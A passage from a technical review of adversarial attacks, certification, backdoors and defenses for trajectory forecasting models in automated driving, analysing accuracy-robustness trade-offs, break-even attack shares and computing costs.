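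Trajectron++ with a map had an ADE of 4.05 m under attack on nuScenes, well below the 7.5 m threshold, so the attack must have failed in many scenes. If the error stayed at the clean value of 1.99 m in those scenes and was near 7.5 m in the rest, the attack succeeded in roughly 37% of scenes. That estimate is close to the attack's 41% success rate at faking a manoeuvre on the same forecaster, compared with 76 to 81% on the forecasters without a map.

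None of these forecasters had a defense. Running DTP-Attack on RobustTraj or SSAT would not require access to their gradients. The natural result to report is the smallest change that causes a given error, with and without the defense. Random forecasters need extra care because a single unlucky draw could produce a "yes" that a second query would not repeat. With smoothing, each query runs the base forecaster once per noisy copy, so 1,000 queries with 20 copies each would take 20,000 runs per scene.

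*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* calls for more work on black-box attacks of this kind, on the grounds that most driving systems do not expose their models. These attacks are just as useful for testing a defense when the model is fully available, because they provide a check on the gradient-based results.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds against any attack on the histories within the certified radius, but only for the property it certifies. In the main *TrajRS* experiments on ETH/UCY, a forecast counts as safe if its ADE is at most 2 m. An attacker could therefore move a forecast 1.5 m sideways without violating the certificate, which can be enough to shift a pedestrian's predicted position from the pavement to the road. There is no guarantee beyond the radius, and the radii are small compared with the perturbation budgets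 of most attacks on cars.

A certified forecaster is still worth attacking. *TrajRS* reports PGD attacks only on the original forecasters. The share of scenes in which a forecaster survives PGD is an upper limit on the share in which it is safe, and the smoothed forecasters' certified share stayed above the original forecasters' limit until the radius approached its maximum. This is fairly good evidence that smoothing helped, although the certificate counts noisy forecasts and PGD attacked single ones. Attacking the smoothed forecasters would show how conservative the certificate is and could also expose programming errors. Each of the 500 test scenes has a 0.1% risk of a wrong confidence limit, so chance should account for at most about 0.5 wrong certificates on average. Several successful attacks within the certified radius would therefore point to a bug.

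The proof treats the map as fixed, since the defense adds noise only to the histories. An attacker who alters the map in effect replaces the forecaster with a different function, for which no one has computed a certificate.

Testing can also miss poisoned training data. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) introduced backdoor attacks on forecasters. The attacker adds training examples that pair a particular pattern, the trigger, with a particular behaviour. The trained forecaster works normally until it encounters the trigger. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) found that standard performance measures do not reveal the backdoor and recommended inspecting the training data by hand.

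A certificate describes the trained network, so a forecaster with a backdoor can still have a valid certificate. Its forecasts may be stable within the certified radius of every ordinary history, while the trigger changes a history by more than that radius. The certificate does limit the effect of a smaller trigger, but an attacker who can choose the trigger has little reason to make it that small.

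### Signs of an inflated result

Several simple checks can reveal that an attack was too weak, and most of them need only a few extra runs.

For a fixed model, error should not fall as the attack budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 0.5 m is also allowed at 1 m. In the smoothing study, however, Trajectron++ with 1 m of control noise had an ADE of 10.8 m on roundabouts under the 0.5 m attack and 10.1 m under the 1 m attack. Either the 1 m search failed to find a perturbation as damaging as the one found at 0.5 m, or the attack used a different forecaster's gradients. Starting the 1 m search from the 0.5 m result rules out the first cause. RobustTraj's FDE of 4.31 m at both budgets under Zhang and colleagues' attack is less suspicious, because a different version of the model was tested at each budget.

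An attack with a very large perturbation budget should ruin the forecast. If the attacker may move every position by up to 20 m, it can make the history look like almost any motion. If the forecaster still does well, either it is ignoring the history or the attack is broken.

Black-box attacks should not do more harm than white-box ones, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. Zhang and colleagues found the two about equally harmful on undefended forecasters. If PGD, a white-box attack, does clearly less harm than a black-box attack on a defended forecaster, the defense has probably made the gradients less useful for finding attacks without making the forecaster much more robust. The same conclusion follows if perturbations computed against the undefended forecaster do more harm to the defended one than perturbations computed against the defended one itself.

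An attack should do far more damage than random perturbations within the same budget. By the rough calculation used for augmentation, it should do about 5 times as much on a nuScenes history. If the attack does barely more damage than the worst of a few hundred random perturbations, its search is probably failing.

An attacked error clearly below the clean one, as in part of the smoothing study, is a warning sign too.

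## Clean accuracy lost and robustness gained

Even when the error under attack passes these checks, a designer has to weigh it against the error on clean histories, which most defenses increase. Some of that increase is hard to avoid. A driver starting a lane change drifts sideways by a few tens of centimetres before the manoeuvre becomes obvious, and an attack with a 0.5 m budget can add the same drift to the history of a car that stays in its lane. A forecaster that learns to ignore the false drift will tend to ignore the real drift too, and will predict real lane changes late.

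### Why a robust classifier can be less accurate

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues described a simple classification problem whose inputs consist of one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones, and proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on it.

A forecaster would face a similar problem if it had to guess whether a car is about to change lanes to the left or to the right. Suppose the car's indicator is correct 95% of the time and the attack cannot change it. Drivers also keep 2.1 cm off centre, towards the side they will move to, and the tracker records 50 positions, each with an independent error of about 5 cm. One position is little help, but the average of all 50 has an error of only 5/√50 ≈ 0.7 cm, so it gives the correct side more than 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every position 4.2 cm the other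 way, the offset is reversed and the average is wrong more than 99% of the time.

In this setting, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most 19δ. If it gets 99% right on clean inputs, it gets at most 19% right under attack. A classifier that relies only on the indicator gets 95% right in both cases. More data would not help, because the conflict lies in the features. In the lane-change example, an attacker can reverse any constant sideways offset smaller than half the budget, or 25 cm for a budget of 0.5 m.

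*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019, a different group from the one that attacked forecasters in 2022) splits a classifier's error under attack into its clean error and a boundary error, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but an attack can push across the decision boundary. The paper's training method, TRADES, minimizes the clean loss plus a penalty on the difference between the outputs for clean and altered inputs. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

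Jiao and colleagues list TRADES among the methods that either can't be applied to forecasting or perform poorly there, since a path has no class label. The idea behind its penalty still carries over, as RobustTraj penalizes changes in the encoded history instead of changes in the output, which TRADES penalizes.

### What carries over to regression

The general point holds for squared error as well. Let R be half the mean squared error of a forecaster f on clean inputs, for a single predicted coordinate, and R_ε the same quantity under attack. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved that

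$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\ \ge\ \frac16\,\mathbb E\sup_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lvert f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\rvert^{2}$$

The right-hand side is large when small changes to the input move the forecast a long way. Robustness must reduce accuracy if every nearly optimal forecaster has this property, but the theorem doesn't imply any loss if at least one of them responds smoothly.

The bound is loose. If an attack can move a forecast by 6 m and the clean error is 1 m, both as root mean squares, the theorem gives an attacked error of at least 3.3 m, whereas the triangle inequality gives at least 5 m.

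The tradeoff between clean and attacked error can be calculated exactly for linear regression. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) showed that with Gaussian inputs, the best compromise is the true set of coefficients, all shrunk by the same factor, even with unlimited data.

A lane-change example shows the size of the effect under their formula. Suppose the sideways drift in a car's history has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the car then moves sideways by four times its drift, and everything else adds an error of 1 m. An attacker may change the drift by 0.25 m. The forecaster with the lowest attacked error then multiplies the drift by about 2.9 instead of 4. This lowers the root-mean-square error under attack from 1.90 to 1.77 m but raises the clean error from 1.00 to 1.14 m. For a car that has drifted 0.5 m, the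 forecaster predicts a sideways movement of 1.45 m instead of the best estimate of 2 m.

The discussion above concerns forecasters that predict a single path. A forecaster that predicts several can use one for the lane change and another for staying in lane, so its best-of-K error may rise much less than the error of its most probable path.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) proved a more encouraging result, though only for classification with two labels. If the classifier can take any shape, adversarial training moves the decision boundary by at most a constant times the budget ε when the ideal boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε when it has corners. The constant depends on the data, so the result does not rule out a large loss of accuracy at a given budget.

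Real datasets are far smaller than the guarantee requires. With d input coordinates, the guarantee needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) samples, where C lies between 1.5 and 3. For a nuScenes history of 8 coordinates and a budget ε of a tenth of the input range, that is more than 10¹² samples, ignoring constant factors, whereas nuScenes has about 50,000.

### When noise in training helps

Adding noise to the training inputs can also lower the clean error. For a linear forecaster with slope θ and input noise ν of standard deviation σ, the expected loss is

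$$\mathbb E\big(y-\theta(x+\nu)\big)^2=(y-\theta x)^2+\sigma^2\theta^2$$

The noise therefore penalizes the model for changing its forecast sharply when the input changes slightly. This helps when data are scarce, because the model then tends to overreact to chance patterns in the training set. With plentiful data there is little overreaction to correct, so the penalty only biases the forecasts.

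The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when they trained on few examples, and reduced it when they used the whole dataset. In linear regression, Javanmard and colleagues proved that it helps when the model has more parameters than training examples and hurts when examples are abundant. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) shows that a model whose clean error is above a certain level can become robust without a trade-off. A mediocre forecaster may therefore be able to improve in both clean accuracy and robustness.

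Bishop proved in 1995 that training with noise amounts to a penalty of this kind, and Schumann and colleagues cite his proof to explain why control noise lowered ADAPT's clean error on roundabouts. However, the error fell when they added noise only at inference, and the improvement disappeared when they also trained with noise, so averaging the forecasts is a likelier explanation.

Clean error can also fail to reveal overfitting that makes a model vulnerable to attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied models that fit noisy training data exactly. Such a model can fit the noise with a spike at each training point. If the spikes are very narrow, its clean error can still shrink as fast as theoretically possible with more data. But an attacker can move the input to the worst spike within reach. If the noise has a standard deviation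 of 1 m, the worst of 100 training points within reach is off by about 2.7 m on average, and the worst of 10,000 by about 4 m. More data can therefore make such a model less robust. Stopping short of an exact fit removes this weakness and need not reduce clean accuracy.

### The break-even share

A designer can put the loss and the gain on one scale by asking how common attacks would have to be. Let c be the increase in clean error, g the decrease in attacked error, and q the share of cases under attack. The defense lowers the average error if qg exceeds (1 − q)c, which happens when q is above

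$$q^{*}=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

The table applies this to ADE figures from Cao and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues and Schumann and colleagues.

| Defense | Forecaster or dataset | Clean loss | Attacked gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTraj | AgentFormer, 0.5 m | 0.05 m | 2.36 m | 2% |
| Control-noise smoothing, with training | Trajectron++ on rounD, 0.5 m | 0.26 m | 5.02 m | 5% |
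| SSAT with MixUp | Argoverse 1 | 0.21 m | 1.44 m | 13% |
| Standard adversarial training | Argoverse 1 | 0.24 m | 1.38 m | 15% |
| SSAT | Argoverse 1 | 0.32 m | 1.66 m | 16% |
| Augmentation and filtering | AgentFormer, 0.5 m | 0.31 m | 0.95 m | 25% |
| Plain adversarial training | AgentFormer, 0.5 m | 0.66 m | 1.28 m | 34% |

RobustTraj and plain adversarial training differ by a factor of 16 on the same forecaster, so the details of the training procedure matter a lot. The ranking within SSAT depends on the dataset. MixUp lowers the break-even share on Argoverse 1 but raises it from 18 to 19% on Argoverse 2 and from 8 to 10% on Apolloscape.

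The result also depends on the attack. Under Zhang and colleagues' milder 2022 attack, with the same 0.5 m budget, RobustTraj's break-even share rises to 9%. Plain adversarial training has no break-even share under this attack because it raises both the clean error and the attacked error, the latter from 2.62 to 2.86 m.

For the certified forecasters, nobody can compute the share yet, because Bahari and colleagues give no measured error under attack.

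### What the share hides

Rows from different studies are not directly comparable. The AgentFormer figures are best-of-5 errors under an attack on every vehicle in the scene, and the attack on Trajectron++ may not have targeted the smoothed forecaster. A 0.26 m increase in clean error is also proportionally larger when that error started at only 0.12 m. Differences in training data further complicate the comparison. Schumann and colleagues found that three forecasters in *STEP* became more robust but less accurate on unaltered data when trained on Argoverse 2 instead of roundabout data.

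The shares are far higher than any plausible rate of attack. One three-second attack in 1,000 hours of driving is a share of about one in 1.2 million, and at that rate none of the defenses in the table lowers the average error. RobustTraj would be worthwhile only if a metre of error under attack did about 25,000 times as much harm as a metre of error in ordinary driving. For plain adversarial training, the factor is about 600,000.

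Factors of that size could be realistic because attackers choose when to act. An attacker can wait until a falsely predicted lane change would make the car brake in front of a lorry, while most ordinary forecast errors concern road users far from the car's path. A defense that also handles tracking errors better would be useful much more often. But any of these defenses has to be justified by the harm that errors cause, which ADE doesn't measure.

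A small average loss of accuracy can also hide a large loss in a few scenes. In the linear lane-change example, the forecaster's extra error is proportional to the drift, so it hardly affects cars that go straight. The third of cars with the largest drifts account for about 80% of the added squared error. Real traffic includes more straight driving than a Gaussian distribution would, which should concentrate the loss further.

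If 5% of road users were turning or changing lanes, and all of RobustTraj's 5 cm average loss in accuracy came from them, their ADE would rise by 1 m. Some evidence suggests the loss is not that concentrated. On clean histories, RobustTraj's 0.5 m version has the same miss rate as the undefended AgentFormer (29%) and the same share of forecasts that leave the road (4%). The same calculation for plain adversarial training gives an implausible 13 m, so its loss must extend to ordinary driving.

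None of the studies of RobustTraj, SSAT or smoothing breaks down clean error by manoeuvre, and there seems to be no such breakdown for any defended forecaster. Evidence from image and text classifiers suggests that the loss of accuracy may be uneven. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that adversarial training can create severe differences in accuracy between groups of data, and that reweighting the classes to correct this lowered overall performance. With little extra work, a designer could sort the clean test scenes by what the road user did next (going straight, turning, changing lanes or braking) and report the error for each group before and after the defense.

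### Settings that trade accuracy for robustness

Each method has a setting that should let a designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. The table shows how error on clean inputs and error under attack changed as researchers varied that setting.

| Defense | Setting | Clean error | Attacked error, or size of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTraj, small AgentFormer | Penalty weight β, 0.1 to 10 | ADE 2.29 to 2.57 m | ADE 3.76 to 3.79 m |
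| SSAT, Argoverse 1 | MixUp, then none | ADE 1.64 to 1.75 m | ADE 3.73 to 3.51 m |
| Control noise with training, Trajectron++ on rounD | σ, 0.25 to 1 m | ADE 0.38 to 0.92 m | ADE 0.54 to 0.89 m |
| Certified EqMotion | σ, lower to higher | FDE 1.2 to 1.4 m | Half-diagonal 0.78 to 0.57 m |

Only MixUp and the certified forecaster's noise level show the expected trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Raising β beyond 0.1 reduces clean accuracy without improving robustness. More control noise increases both clean and attacked error for the 0.5 m attack, but for the 1 m attack, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 m lowers the attacked error from 1.10 to 0.93 m.

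The break-even formula also applies to a single change of setting. Dropping MixUp from SSAT on Argoverse 1 raises clean error by 0.11 m and lowers error under attack by 0.22 m, so it reduces average error only if more than a third of all cases are attacks. This break-even share is twice that for SSAT as a whole. For the step in control noise under the 1 m attack, the share is 41%.

Certified EqMotion has diminishing returns too. When its FDE rises from 1.2 to 1.3 m, the half-diagonal shrinks by 13 cm, but it shrinks by only 8 cm over the next 10 cm of error. Beyond about 1.3 m, extra noise probably increases the largest possible distance from the true endpoint.

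### Computing costs

Adversarial training adds most of its computation during training, whereas smoothing adds a lot to every forecast. Plain adversarial training with two PGD steps takes about three passes through the network per training step, and RobustTraj takes about four. Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer for 50 epochs and Social-GAN for 100 on Nvidia V100 graphics cards, but they give no training times. SSAT needs about 21 passes per scene if its training attack takes the 20 steps listed in the supplement, but it starts from a normally trained forecaster, which limits how many scenes it has to process. When forecasting, RobustTraj uses the same network architecture as the undefended model, and SSAT adds only a small encoder and decoder.

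Smoothing adds almost no computation to training, even when the designer trains on noisy histories. But each forecast takes 20 runs of the forecaster in Schumann and colleagues' version and 100 in Bahari and colleagues' version, plus several denoising steps for each noisy copy of the history. The denoiser is small, with four convolutional blocks and two linear layers, and it needs training only once for all forecasters that use the same kind of history.

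By a rough calculation, 20-copy smoothing on one car would take about 33 hours of driving to match the extra computation that RobustTraj adds to training. With 50,000 training scenes and 50 epochs, RobustTraj's three extra passes per step add 7.5 million passes. Each pass includes backpropagation and so takes about as much computation as three forecasts, so the total equals about 22.5 million forecasts. A car that forecasts the whole scene ten times a second makes 36,000 forecasts an hour, and smoothing adds 19 runs to each, or 684,000 an hour.

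Smoothing is more flexible in return, because a designer can change its noise level or switch it off without modifying the network. Each new value of β or the MixUp ratio requires another training run.
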